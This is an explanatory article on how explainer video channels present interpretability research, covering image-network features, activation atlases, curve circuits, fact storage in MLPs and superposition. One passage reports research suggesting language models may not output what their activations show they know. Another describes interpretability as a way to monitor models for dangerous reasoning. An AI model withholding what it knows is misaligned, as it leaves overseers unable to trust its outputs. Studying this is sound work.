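# How machine-learning explainer channels present interpretability research and the opacity of AI models

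## What explainer channels do and what interpretability researchers study

Explainer channels are video series, most of them on YouTube, that teach technical subjects to people outside the field. Since 2024, some of them have covered interpretability, the research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained AI model. The main examples are Stephen Welch's Welch Labs and Grant Sanderson's 3Blue1Brown. Modern AI models are opaque, meaning that the engineers who build a model can read every number in it but cannot say why it produces a particular output. A video about interpretability gives viewers some impression of how opaque these models are and whether they should worry about it.

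### The two channels

Welch posted his first video in 2014 because he was frustrated with the material then available on neural networks, and it had 1,000 views by the next morning. In an interview for The Aperiodical's *-e^iπ to Watch* (2025), a series about mathematical video channels, he said that he had gone full time only the year before and worked with a couple of freelancers. He aims to make one video a month, each about 20 minutes long. The videos mix overhead shots of hand drawing with computer animation, and are meant for keen high-school students, college students and anyone else with some technical background. He spends much of his research time on the history behind a topic.

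Sanderson's channel grew out of a project to write his own library for animating mathematics. Welch now uses that library, Manim, too. Sanderson's videos run from 10 to 30 minutes. He told The Aperiodical that he hopes to reach anyone with high-school mathematics while still interesting professionals, but that he rarely succeeds. A copy of Wikipedia's article *3Blue1Brown* lists 8.15 million subscribers and 725 million views on 5 March 2026, up from 7.38 million subscribers in June 2025, according to vidIQ's *3Blue1Brown YouTube Channel Stats* (2025).

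In *About*, Sanderson advises other makers never to start with definitions and to put concrete examples before general frameworks, because the best order for teaching is often very different from the correct logical order. A video that follows this advice can be faithful to a paper while sharing almost none of its structure, so a comparison has to go claim by claim.

Sanderson has relied mainly on his viewers for money. By March 2021 he had almost 8,000 supporters on Patreon, a platform for regular contributions to creators, and Dropbox's *Grant Sanderson channels his passion for math into marvelously intuitive explainer videos* (2021) describes them as his dominant source of funding. In a message on 3Blue1Brown's site recommending Patreon as an employer, he says it was vital to making the videos his career. He also took sponsors for a while, including the trading firm Jane Street, which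 paid for one video some years before its post *We're sponsoring SoME3*. He says he stopped because advertising rewards creators for showing the advertisement to as many people as possible, whereas patrons pay for lessons they find meaningful.

His videos now carry no sponsorships, but 3Blue1Brown has recruiting partners. The career fair on *3b1b Talent* includes Jane Street and several firms that make chips or software for running AI models, such as MatX, Luminal AI and DeepInfra. It does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

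Welch sells books. He told The Aperiodical that his first task was to build a business that would let him keep making videos full time. He had one book out, on imaginary numbers, and expected to finish another, on AI, by December 2025. A reposted copy of the description of Welch Labs' *The most complex model we actually understand* (2025) offers the AI book for sale, links to a Patreon page, and lists a 40-second segment on the book, about thirteen minutes into the video. Neither man names an AI laboratory as a source of income, but a book about AI and a careers page for AI hardware firms both do better when people find AI exciting.

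The two also differ in how they check their work. In the same reposted description, Welch thanks three researchers for discussing their papers with him and says he tried but failed to reach an OpenAI team about the origin of one of its discoveries. One of the three is Neel Nanda, who, according to the podcast AXRP (2023), had worked with Chris Olah at Anthropic and was about to join DeepMind. Welch also publishes code for the animations in a repository listed on nbviewer, a site that displays programmers' notebooks. Talking to researchers should catch errors, but a video maker who learns a subject from its leading researchers may also adopt their view of how well the field is progressing.

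In his published account of his method, Sanderson discusses viewers more than researchers. He goes through many drafts, tries lessons out on people, and shows new videos early to patrons, whose questions he sometimes answers in the final version. In 3Blue1Brown's *Because why not make a booth at my own career fair?* he calls the channel a personal project and says he is not hiring writers or researchers, though he will pay a freelance co-author who pitches a topic. Welch has appeared as a guest in *But how do AI images and videos actually work?*

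### How a network computes, and why it is opaque

A neural network is a very long calculation built out of very short ones. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in some numbers and multiplies each by a fixed number, its weight. It adds up the results together with one more fixed number, the bias, and then applies a simple rule to the total. A common rule replaces anything negative with zero. With two inputs the whole operation is

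activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ the weights and b the bias. The weights stay the same once training ends. The activation changes with every input.

Suppose both weights are 1 and the bias is −0.5. Suppose also that x₁ is 1 when a picture contains a cat's ear, x₂ is 1 when it contains a car's bumper, and each is otherwise 0. An ear alone gives 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and a bumper alone also gives 0.5. With neither, the total is −0.5, which the rule turns into 0. The arithmetic is easy to check, but someone who sees only the activation 0.5 cannot tell whether the picture shows an ear or a bumper. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic.

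A second neuron receives the same inputs, with weights 1 and −1 and no bias. Its activation is 1 for an ear and 0 for a bumper. Neither neuron alone picks out bumpers, but the first activation minus half of the second is 0.5 for a bumper and 0 for an ear. The bumper is a feature, a property of the input that the network represents, and here a combination of neurons represents it. If the two activations are the coordinates of a point on a sheet of paper, the combination corresponds to a direction on the sheet. Researchers usually assume that features in large models are also directions, in a space with thousands of coordinates.

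The example is easy because it came with labels. In a real network, the inputs to most neurons are the activations of earlier neurons, the weights can number in the billions, and nobody has written down what any of these numbers stands for. A program sets the weights during training, typically starting from random values, then repeatedly measuring the network's error and shifting the weights slightly in whatever direction reduces it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers from companies, universities and non-profit groups, points out that developers need only design this training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the resulting mechanisms.

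Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, contrasts chatbots with ordinary software. A video game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there, but no one can trace a chatbot's sentence back to such a decision. This opacity is different from secrecy, because a model remains just as opaque when a company publishes all its weights.

Language models add one more piece of vocabulary. Most of them are transformers, a design that splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. Every layer of the network reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back:

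new list = old list + output of the layer

This running list is the residual stream. Some parts of a layer carry information from one token to another, while others work on each token separately, and all of them add to the same stream. The model's scores for the next token come from the stream's final state. According to machine-made notes on Welch Labs' *The Dark Matter of AI [Mechanistic Interpretability]* (2024), Gemma, a Google model, has 26 such layers. A researcher who stops the calculation halfway finds the sum of everything the earlier layers have added, but the list doesn't record which layer added what.

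Early researchers hoped to understand networks by studying single neurons. This approach had a precedent in neuroscience's "neuron doctrine", which treats the individual nerve cell as the unit of function. But as Sharkey and colleagues recount, researchers found polysemantic neurons in both artificial networks and brains, and attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, were no easier to label. One proposed explanation is superposition, the idea that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. In much of the work that reached YouTube, researchers were trying to find a better unit than the neuron, most prominently with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations in terms of a large learned dictionary of directions.

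### What interpretability is for

Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that the videos mostly cover, tries to identify the algorithm a network has learned. Sharkey and colleagues set a demanding standard, under which understanding a network's decisions means knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Researchers usually reverse engineer the network by breaking it into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing that hypothesis. Others start from a human concept and look for the components that match it, though they risk finding activations that correlate with the concept but play no part in producing the output.

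The safety argument is that people who can see a model's mechanisms could monitor it for signs of dangerous reasoning and predict what it will do in untested situations. Amodei adds that interpretability has to advance quickly to mature in time to matter, because AI as a whole is further ahead and moving very fast. Researchers came to disagree openly in 2025 about whether interpretability can make AI safe at all.

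Interpretability is appealing as science because researchers can record and alter everything in an artificial network, which no one can do with a brain. Networks may also have learned things that people do not know. A network that predicts the structure of proteins better than any human-designed tool presumably represents something about proteins that biologists could extract. Even small networks have surprised researchers. Sharkey and colleagues cite one that learned a simple kind of addition using a wave-based method that researchers worked out only afterwards.

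Finally, engineers want to edit a model's mechanisms to change its behaviour, make it cheaper to run, or establish enough trust to use it where mistakes have serious consequences. This is the weakest argument that interpretability is necessary because, as the review acknowledges, people can produce a capability without understanding it. The field still has a long way to go on most of its goals, according to the review.

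### Three questions to put to a video

A video should be compared with the version of the paper that its maker could have read at the time. A 2024 video can report a 2024 paper correctly even if later work undermined the paper, and it would be unfair to mark the video down for that. Papers also change between versions. Sharkey and colleagues circulated their review in January 2025, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it that September.

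Every explainer video leaves out most of its source, usually without harm, but some omissions change the meaning. In the reposted description of his late-2025 video, Welch mentions a harmless cut: he dropped one of four wave components from an illustration because it would have required a digression without making the argument easier to follow. A video would mislead viewers if it showed a feature with a memorable label and some striking examples but didn't mention that the researchers had not tested whether the feature affects the output. Each statement could be true, but viewers would think someone had found a cause when the evidence showed only a correlation.

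A video can present opacity as a danger, an open puzzle or a solved matter, and the literature contains all three framings. Amodei heads a part of his essay "The Dangers of Ignorance", while Sharkey and colleagues refer to open problems in the title of their review. Welch's *The most complex model we actually understand* announces a success but also implies that no one understands larger models. Since a single video can move between framings, identifying them requires looking at how the maker introduces the problem, what they treat as established, and where they leave the problem at the end.

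Titles and thumbnails need a separate judgement, because their job is to win a click. Baugues (2025), in *YouTube Based DevRel*, a talk for people who promote software to developers, tells video makers to invest significant time in both, under the name of "packaging". He was not speaking of these two channels, but Welch's titles fit the advice. A mirror of his video list shows a habit of pairing a hook with the technical subject in brackets, as in *How DeepSeek Rewrote the Transformer [MLA]*. Sanderson tends towards plain questions such as *But What is a Neural Network?*

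A thumbnail has no room for a qualification that may take five minutes of the video, so an alarming title on a careful video can mislead people who scroll past, even if it misleads no one who watches. Channels don't always invent their hooks. According to the machine-made notes on Welch's video, "dark matter" came from Chris Olah, as an analogy for the features that researchers have not managed to extract.

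## Summer 2024: two videos on what image networks detect

Much of the early work on interpretability dealt with image classifiers, networks that score a picture against a fixed list of labels, such as "tabby cat" or "hot dog". In 2024 two channels explained this work within weeks of each other. Rational Animations, a channel largely about the risks of AI, released *What Do Neural Networks Really Learn?* around mid-June. Arthur Frost wrote the script for the video, which runs seventeen and a half minutes. Welch Labs' *The moment we stopped understanding AI [AlexNet]* (2024) followed on 1 July. Second-hand accounts of Welch's video, several of them machine-generated, agree on its outline but don't reliably show how carefully he qualified his claims.

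### From edges to faces

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, an image classifier, at the University of Toronto in 2012. Writing for the Computer History Museum, Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, credits it with starting today's prevailing approach to AI. Welch approaches it by way of ChatGPT, according to Massa Medi's *The moment we stopped understanding AI [AlexNet]*, a written reworking of the video. He shows that the chatbot is a long stack of matrix multiplications, with nothing in it that looks like intelligence, and then turns to AlexNet because there he can make pictures out of the learned numbers. (A viewer caught a slip in the ChatGPT passage, and Welch printed the correction in the description of *The moment we stopped understanding AI [AlexNet]*.)

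AlexNet's first layer contains 96 small filters, also called kernels. The network slides each filter across the picture, multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath it, and adds up the products. For example, a filter two pixels wide with weights −1 and 1 gives −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7 over a dark pixel of brightness 0.2 followed by a bright one of 0.9. Over two equal pixels it gives 0. This filter detects edges where dark changes to bright, and its results across the whole picture form a grid, called an activation map, that shows where those edges are.

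First-layer weights multiply red, green and blue values directly, so anyone can print a filter as a small colour picture. Most of AlexNet's first-layer filters show edges at various angles or blobs of colour. A second-layer filter takes in 96 activation maps instead of three colours, and there is no natural way to print that. Welch reasonably draws the line between readable and unreadable filters after the first layer. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues also treat the first hidden layer as the one part of these networks that researchers have historically understood.

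For deeper layers, Welch looks at which pictures produce the highest activations. He credits a video by Jason Yosinski with inspiring many of his visuals. The video demonstrates a tool that Yosinski and colleagues described in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015). The tool displays activations live while a person moves in front of a webcam. One filter in AlexNet's fifth layer responds to faces, although nobody gave the network a label for faces. The training data helps explain this. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which AlexNet trained, has very few classes for people, but as Carter and colleagues point out, people appear in many of the photographs. In the network they studied, the activations for people count towards labels such as "bow tie" and "flute".

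### Making an image that excites a neuron

Photographs that excite a neuron can be misleading about what it detects, because some things often appear together. If every photograph shows a dog on grass, the neuron may be responding to the dog or to the grass. Feature visualisation avoids this problem by generating a new image that excites the neuron. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) explains the method, which resembles training except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change.

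A program fills an image with random noise, runs it through the network and records the activation of the chosen neuron. For every pixel, it works out how much the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter, and adjusts the pixel accordingly:

new pixel = old pixel + step size × (rise in activation per unit rise in that pixel)

The method repeats this many times. Everything in the finished image is there because it raised the activation, so the method provides evidence about what causes the activation, which a collection of photographs can't provide.

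Without further constraints, however, the program produces fine-grained patterns that strongly activate the neuron but look like static, for reasons researchers only partly understand. To prevent this, researchers can blur the image at each step, though this also weakens real edges. They can shift, rotate and rescale it at random between steps, so that only patterns robust to such changes survive. Or they can add a second model that has learned what real pictures look like. This produces the most photographic results but leaves it unclear which parts came from the network under study and which from the second model.

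Frost spends time on this problem, showing the static, the random shifting that suppresses it, and the technique of building the image from smooth waves instead of separate pixels. The accounts of Welch's video mention only that an optimisation process makes the images. That omission is reasonable in a video that covers so much else, but a viewer who sees only the finished picture may think it directly shows what the neuron detects, when some of its natural appearance comes from constraints that researchers imposed.

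A single image can also show too little of what activates a neuron. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe a neuron whose optimised image looks like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. When they optimised several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, but all had fur. The neuron also responded to a photograph of a spoon with a texture and colour close to dog fur. For another neuron, number 55 in a layer called mixed4e, the same technique produced cats, foxes and cars. By 2020 Olah, writing with a different group, had described that neuron as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The two lists only partly overlap, and describing a neuron is still partly a matter of judgement.

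### Drawing hundreds of dimensions on a sheet of paper

Near its end, AlexNet represents each picture as a list of 4,096 numbers, which Welch treats as a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Pictures whose points lie close together usually show the same kind of thing, such as elephants, even when their pixels have little in common. Welch uses the activation atlas to show the whole space.

Carter and colleagues made their atlases from a million ImageNet photographs. From each photograph they took the activations at one random position in a chosen layer, a list of perhaps 512 numbers. A program called UMAP then placed each list on a flat sheet, keeping similar lists close together where possible. The researchers laid a grid over the sheet, averaged the lists in each cell, and used feature visualisation to make an image for each average. The result is a patchwork in which animal heads shade into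 fur, fur into legs, and legs into sand and water.

No flat map of this kind can show every distance accurately. On a sheet of paper, at most three points can be the same distance from one another, while in 512 dimensions 513 points can. If the network represents tigers, zebras, leopards and rabbits as equally different, the map has to place some pairs closer than others. UMAP preserves only some of the local neighbourhoods, and a different program or different settings can produce a different map. Averaging the activations in a cell can also mislead, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) average to (0.5, 0.5), a combination that perhaps no photograph produced.

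According to Medi, Welch follows one path across the atlas from zebras through tigers and leopards to rabbits, and another along which the size and number of pieces of fruit change. The fruit path comes from the article, where Carter and colleagues caution that they drew such paths afterwards, on the flat map, and do not necessarily know how the paths behave in the original space. A smooth transition between tigers and leopards on the map is therefore weak evidence of one in the network. None of the accounts of the video includes this warning.

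The atlas also comes from another network. Welch sells posters of the atlas, and their names on the page for Welch Labs' video include "mixed4c" and "mixed5b", which are layers of InceptionV1, a network that won the ImageNet classification contest in 2014. The method should work on AlexNet as well, so the explanation still mostly holds, but viewers cannot conclude from the atlas that AlexNet itself learned these particular concepts.

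The best evidence that an atlas captures something real came from an experiment. While using an atlas to compare "grey whale" with "great white shark", Carter and colleagues noticed an image that resembled both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top label became "great white shark". They then tried ten patches of this sort, each on 1,000 photographs, and changed the label to the intended one in about two out of five cases. Predicting a mistake from the atlas and then causing it is far more persuasive than the atlas's appearance, but the researchers tested only one network and warned that many pairs of classes have no such patch. The accounts of Welch's video don't mention the experiment.

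### Did understanding stop in 2012?

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Its five best guesses missed the correct label about 15% of the time, compared with about 26% for conventional methods, according to Manning's *The AlexNet Moment*. Those methods relied on features that experts had designed by hand over many years, such as SIFT, an algorithm for describing a patch of an image so that a program can recognise it at another size. An engineer could explain why each step was there, but nobody could do that for AlexNet because training had set all 60 million of its parameters. According to timestamped notes on the Welch Labs video, its title means that researchers gave up explanation in return for performance.

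That describes well how the field's preferred method changed, but neural networks were already opaque before they started to beat other methods in 2012. Yann LeCun's LeNet-5, a 1990s network that read handwritten digits, had about 60,000 parameters, and training set those too. Researchers had already begun to look for ways to see inside such networks. In their history of feature visualisation, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert trace its core idea to a 2009 paper by Erhan and colleagues, three years before AlexNet.

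One viewer made a similar complaint in a comment on the Welch Labs video, arguing that the hand-built systems were no easier to understand and that the video itself shows that understanding has improved since AlexNet. The first claim goes too far, since a designer at least knows what each part of a hand-built system is for. The second is correct, and most of the evidence for it comes from InceptionV1.

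### What researchers explained afterwards

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, and his colleagues spent thousands of hours studying InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. Their strongest example is a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at a different angle. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Images optimised to activate the neurons contain curves, and so do the photographs that activate them most. Artificially generated curves also activate them, but only near the angle each neuron detects, and straight lines and sharp corners do not activate them strongly. As a photograph of a curve rotates, one neuron's activation falls while that of the neuron for the next angle rises, and the family covers the full circle.

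The other three arguments come from the weights. A curve neuron takes its input largely from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. Along the line of the curve, the weights are positive for early detectors at a matching angle and negative for those at the opposite angle. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used this reading to set the weights of artificial curve neurons by hand, and their responses to drawn curves approximated those of the original neurons. This comes close to the standard in the review by Sharkey and colleagues, where understanding a mechanism means being able to predict what it will do.

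Frost covers all this well. He explains the rotation test and the hand-written replacement, and shows how curves combine into circles and how left-facing and right-facing dog heads feed a general dog-head neuron. He is slightly too confident that curve detectors appear in every image network. Olah and colleagues found them in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully, but described their evidence that features recur across networks as anecdotal. He also dates the circuits articles to May 2020, but the first came out in March 2020 and *Curve Circuits* in January 2021.

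More seriously, Frost omits what happens to InceptionV1's car detector in the next layer. He describes how the network combines windows at the top with wheels at the bottom to detect cars, and presents this as a success. But Olah and colleagues reported that the next layer has no pure car detector and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, because later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear together. Frost later discusses polysemantic neurons, using the cat, fox and car example, and mentions that unrelated features may share a neuron because they seldom occur together. But he says that researchers are unsure why this happens, and doesn't mention that the car circuit was their best clue.

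This is a major obstacle to reverse engineering a network. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. Even the known family of curve detectors turned out to be incomplete. In June 2024, the month of Frost's video, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reported additional curve features, found with sparse autoencoders, that filled gaps in the family and were not visible in single neurons. The same method separated some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. The report was very early and used selected examples, but it concerned the best-studied neurons in one of the best-studied networks, where four years of work had missed these features.

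### How the two videos present opacity

Frost says within the first minute or two that opaque models already influence hiring, healthcare and criminal justice, and that many experts believe future ones could pose existential risks. In its description of *What Do Neural Networks Really Learn?*, Rational Animations singles out safety as a reason to learn what networks have learned. Near the end, Frost mentions that researchers can ask a language model a question and read an answer from its activations that is often more accurate than the one it outputs. He concludes that in some sense language models aren't telling us what they know. This is the most ominous remark in the video, but Frost spends only a few seconds on it and doesn't describe the experiments, after spending a quarter of an hour carefully presenting evidence about how networks detect dogs and curves.

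Welch, as far as the accounts show, doesn't discuss harm. He mentions Anthropic's then-recent experiment in which a language model began to identify as the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers raised one feature's activation, and treats it as a curiosity. In Medi's version, he says that for every concept people recognise inside a model there are thousands that resist explanation, some of which may have no word in any human language. He finishes by wondering whether the next breakthrough will come from greater scale or from a neglected idea. He presents opacity as an open puzzle and something of a marvel, so only his video's title is alarming. The other video has a milder title, though it does treat opacity as dangerous.

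The claim about thousands of inexplicable concepts is also more pessimistic than the research on image networks. After thousands of hours of study, Olah and colleagues believed that the typical neuron, or in some cases a combination of neurons, was understandable, and that many that had seemed mysterious were doing something simple. They acknowledged that other researchers were deeply skeptical and that they had studied only a small part of a single vision model. Welch's pictures come from image networks, though he may have been thinking of language models, where there was less reason for optimism.

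Both makers used *Feature Visualization*, but their videos give different impressions of progress because each maker chose a different second source. Welch used an atlas, which displays a whole layer at once without explaining any of it in detail, so viewers get a sense of how much the layer contains. Frost used a circuit, which is small enough for viewers to follow to the end. Frost therefore shows more success than Welch despite being more worried, which is consistent because someone who thinks opacity is dangerous has good reason to show that people can reduce it. Neither maker's mood comes from *Zoom In*, where Olah and colleagues compare their work to early microscopy and hope that other scientists will take it seriously.

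## August 2024: 3Blue1Brown on how language models store facts

Two months after the AlexNet video, Sanderson took up the opacity of language models in *How might LLMs store facts*, released on 31 August 2024. The video opens with a model that completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The fact must be stored somewhere in the model's weights, and Sanderson explains where it might be and how the model could retrieve it. He spends most of the 22 minutes building a small mechanism that would work, then discusses why real models probably store facts less neatly. Sanderson and Sun (2024) adapted the video into a written lesson with the same title, in which Sanderson acknowledges an error in the video's most striking demonstration.

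### A neuron for Michael Jordan

Sanderson places his mechanism in a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, the part of a transformer layer that works on each token separately. He uses the dimensions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model whose residual stream holds 12,288 numbers for each token. Each MLP turns those numbers into 49,152 neuron activations, turns the activations back into 12,288 numbers, and adds the result to the stream. GPT-3 has 96 MLPs, which together contain about 116 billion of its 175 billion parameters.

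The example relies on the dot product, which multiplies two vectors (lists of numbers) entry by entry and adds up the results. For two vectors of length 1, it is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Sanderson assumes that three nearly perpendicular directions, M, J and B, represent the first name Michael, the surname Jordan and basketball. If E is the list of numbers for a token, M·E is 1 when E represents someone called Michael and 0 or less otherwise. J·E does the same for Jordan. He also assumes that an earlier attention step has copied "Michael" to the position of the token "Jordan", because an MLP has no access to neighbouring tokens.

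One neuron can then detect the full name. Its weights are the sum M + J, its bias is −1, and it replaces negative totals with zero, a rule that programmers call ReLU:

neuron = max(0, (M + J)·E − 1)

| Name | M·E | J·E | Total with bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Phelps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alexis Jordan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Serena Williams | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

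The neuron works as an AND gate, active only when both conditions hold. Without the bias, either name alone would partly activate it. Without the ReLU, a person with neither name would produce −1, and the layer would subtract basketball from that person's description.

A second set of weights, one column per neuron, determines what each active neuron adds to the stream. Sanderson sets this neuron's column to the basketball direction:

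new E = E + neuron × B

The same column could also include the Chicago Bulls and the number 23, so one neuron could supply many facts about one person. Sanderson says that this is how an MLP could store a fact "at least in principle". He explains that in every MLP, the weights into a neuron define a direction and the weights out of it determine what it adds, but that he made up the specific weights in his example. Experiments would have to show whether any neuron in a real model has weights like these.

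### What DeepMind found when it looked

Sanderson tells viewers that a conversation with Neel Nanda inspired the layout, and that the athletes come from work Google DeepMind researchers had posted the previous December. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied how Pythia 2.8B, an openly available language model, matches 1,500 athletes to baseball, basketball or American football. Early attention steps add the first name to the surname's position, five MLPs process the sum, and a simple linear calculation can then read off the sport. With everything else removed, this part of the model still named the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

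In the third post of the series, the Google DeepMind team then tried to explain how the five MLPs do it. They gave Sanderson's gate, ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan − 1), as the simplest way to compute an AND. Using a separate neuron for each athlete would be inefficient, so they tested a version in which many neurons each compute an AND directly from the raw names for some subset of the athletes. Together, these neurons produce all the facts the model stores about a person.

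If this were right, the five MLPs would work independently of one another. But performance fell significantly when the researchers cut the connections between them by replacing one MLP's contribution to another with its average. The same neurons should also matter for every fact about an athlete. To test this, the team took nine facts that Pythia knew about Michael Jordan, disabled neurons one at a time, and compared the effects. A neuron's importance for one fact was almost unrelated to its importance for another, except for two facts that were both years.

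Their most elegant test measures how much of the AND a neuron computes itself. For any quantity f inside the model, they calculated

excess = f(Michael Jordan) − f(Keith Jordan) − f(Michael Smith) + f(Keith Smith)

If f merely adds a contribution from each name, the excess is zero. In Sanderson's gate, the totals before the ReLU give 1 − 0 − 0 + (−1) = 0, and the activations after it give 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the neuron's ReLU accounts for the entire excess. Among the neurons in Pythia that directly affected the answer, the ReLU's median share of the excess was about 23%. Earlier MLPs had already produced much of it. The team warned that the experiment was complex and involved subjective choices, but its result agrees with the effect of cutting the connections.

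There is a good reason for a network to use several steps. Suppose a neuron adds up one contribution from the first name and one from the surname. Its totals for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, both basketball players, then have the same sum as its totals for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. If the neuron is active for both players, it must also be active for at least one of the mixed-up names. The team suggested that the early MLPs scramble each full name into a nearly unique pattern, and that later MLPs look up the sport from that pattern. This was partly true at best. Most of the MLPs went 60 to 70% of the way towards breaking the additive relationship between the names. But the sport became readable gradually from layer to layer, whereas pure scrambling would have hidden it until the lookup began.

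They also found one neuron that distinguished baseball players from other athletes fairly well, and disabling it made the model worse at predicting baseball. It was the clearest neuron in the study, but it was still polysemantic, since on other text it was active for "External" in "External Links" and for "goal" in "football goalkeeping".

Nanda and colleagues gave up after the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work, and judged that they had mostly failed at their main goal. They suspect there may be little to find. A rule, such as the one for adding numbers, has intermediate steps that researchers can look for. But the fact that Tim Duncan plays basketball has almost nothing to do with the fact that George Brett plays baseball, so a network has to memorise each separately, and training does not favour doing this in a way that people can read. They recommend treating the early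 MLPs as a lookup table and studying how later layers use the results.

Sanderson describes this work correctly but gently. He says that a full understanding of how models store facts remains unsolved and that the researchers had some interesting partial results. Near the end, he adds that individual neurons very rarely represent a single clean feature such as Michael Jordan. Viewers could still conclude that the AND gate is right in outline and that real models just spread it over many neurons, which is close to the version that the DeepMind team tested and rejected. Saying so would have taken only a sentence and made the example more interesting, by showing that a simple mechanism can be sufficient to store a fact without being the one that real models use.

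Other evidence from before the video also points away from a single gate. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that models recall facts through several distinct mechanisms, whose contributions add up to favour the correct answer. More than a year after the video, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, still described the mechanisms of fact storage as unclear. They took the opposite approach to DeepMind, constructing MLPs that store chosen facts. Sanderson's example is also a construction, and it works well as one because it shows exactly what an MLP computes and proves that an MLP can store a fact, regardless of how Pythia recalls facts about athletes.

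### Superposition without sparsity

Sanderson uses superposition to explain why single neurons rarely have clear meanings. A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions. If a model gave each feature its own perpendicular direction, changing one feature would not affect the others, but the model could represent only n features. If the directions need only be nearly perpendicular, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. A model could therefore store far more features than it has dimensions, and each feature would appear as a combination of neurons.

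This is accurate but incomplete, because nearly perpendicular directions interfere with one another. If M and J are 85 degrees apart, their dot product is about 0.087. A list E that represents only "Michael" then gives the Jordan neuron a total of 1 + 0.087 − 1 = 0.087, so the layer adds a small amount of the basketball direction to every such list. A bias of −1.1 would remove this error, but if many features are present at once, their small errors can add up to more than any reasonable bias would remove. Superposition works only if few features are active at the same time, a condition called sparsity, which neither the video nor the written lesson mentions.

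*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, is the main source on the subject, and sparsity is its central condition. Three arrows on a sheet of paper can show why sparsity matters. Each arrow represents a feature and has length 1, and all three start from the same point, 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −1/2. Adding up the arrows of the active features stores them. Taking the dot product of that sum with a feature's arrow, and replacing any negative result with zero, reads the feature back.

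When only one feature is active, the sum is that feature's arrow. This gives 1 for the active feature and −1/2 for each of the other two, which becomes 0. The network has stored three features in two dimensions and recovered the active one exactly.

When two features are active, each gives 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, so both are recovered at half strength. The third gives −1/2 − 1/2 = −1, which becomes 0.

When all three features are active, the arrows sum to zero, so the network can't distinguish this case from one in which no feature is active.

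Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often these cases occur. Suppose each feature is independently active with probability p and has the value 1 when it is active. The average squared error of the triangle is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. A network could instead give two features perpendicular arrows and always guess the average value of the third, for an error of p(1 − p). If each feature is active 1% of the time, the errors are about 0.00015 and 0.0099, so the triangle's error is about 65 times smaller. The errors are equal when p is 1/3, and above that, leaving out the third feature gives the smaller error.

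Elhage and colleagues found this switch in small trained networks. The networks compressed a list of features x into a shorter list h and then reconstructed it:

h = Wx

reconstruction = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the weight matrix W is one feature's direction, Wᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of biases. The researchers generated the data themselves, so they could set how important each feature was and how often it was active. They gave one network five features and two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important in perpendicular directions and did not store the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

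Replacing negative values with zero is essential here, because otherwise a single active feature in the triangle would also produce two false readings of −1/2. Elhage and colleagues showed that a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. Sanderson carefully introduces this step, the ReLU, for his AND gate, but he doesn't return to it when he explains superposition, where it matters just as much.

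In the toy networks, features that often occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, while features that rarely did were more likely to interfere with each other. The car and dog features that share neurons in InceptionV1 fit this pattern.

Sparsity is plausible in language models as well. Elhage and colleagues point out that models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including some of the paper's authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. A model could store many such people in overlapping directions because so few of them appear in any one passage. Facts about athletes are an especially good case because the model never needs to recall at the same token that Michael Jordan plays basketball and that Babe Ruth plays baseball.

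### Calculating with overlapping features

Sanderson applies the argument to the neurons inside an MLP as well as to the residual stream. He suggests that GPT-3 might test for many more than 50,000 properties in each MLP if it uses combinations of neurons. This is a stronger claim than the one about the residual stream, because neurons compute with features as well as holding them. Fitting more directions into a space does not by itself show that a network can compute with all of them.

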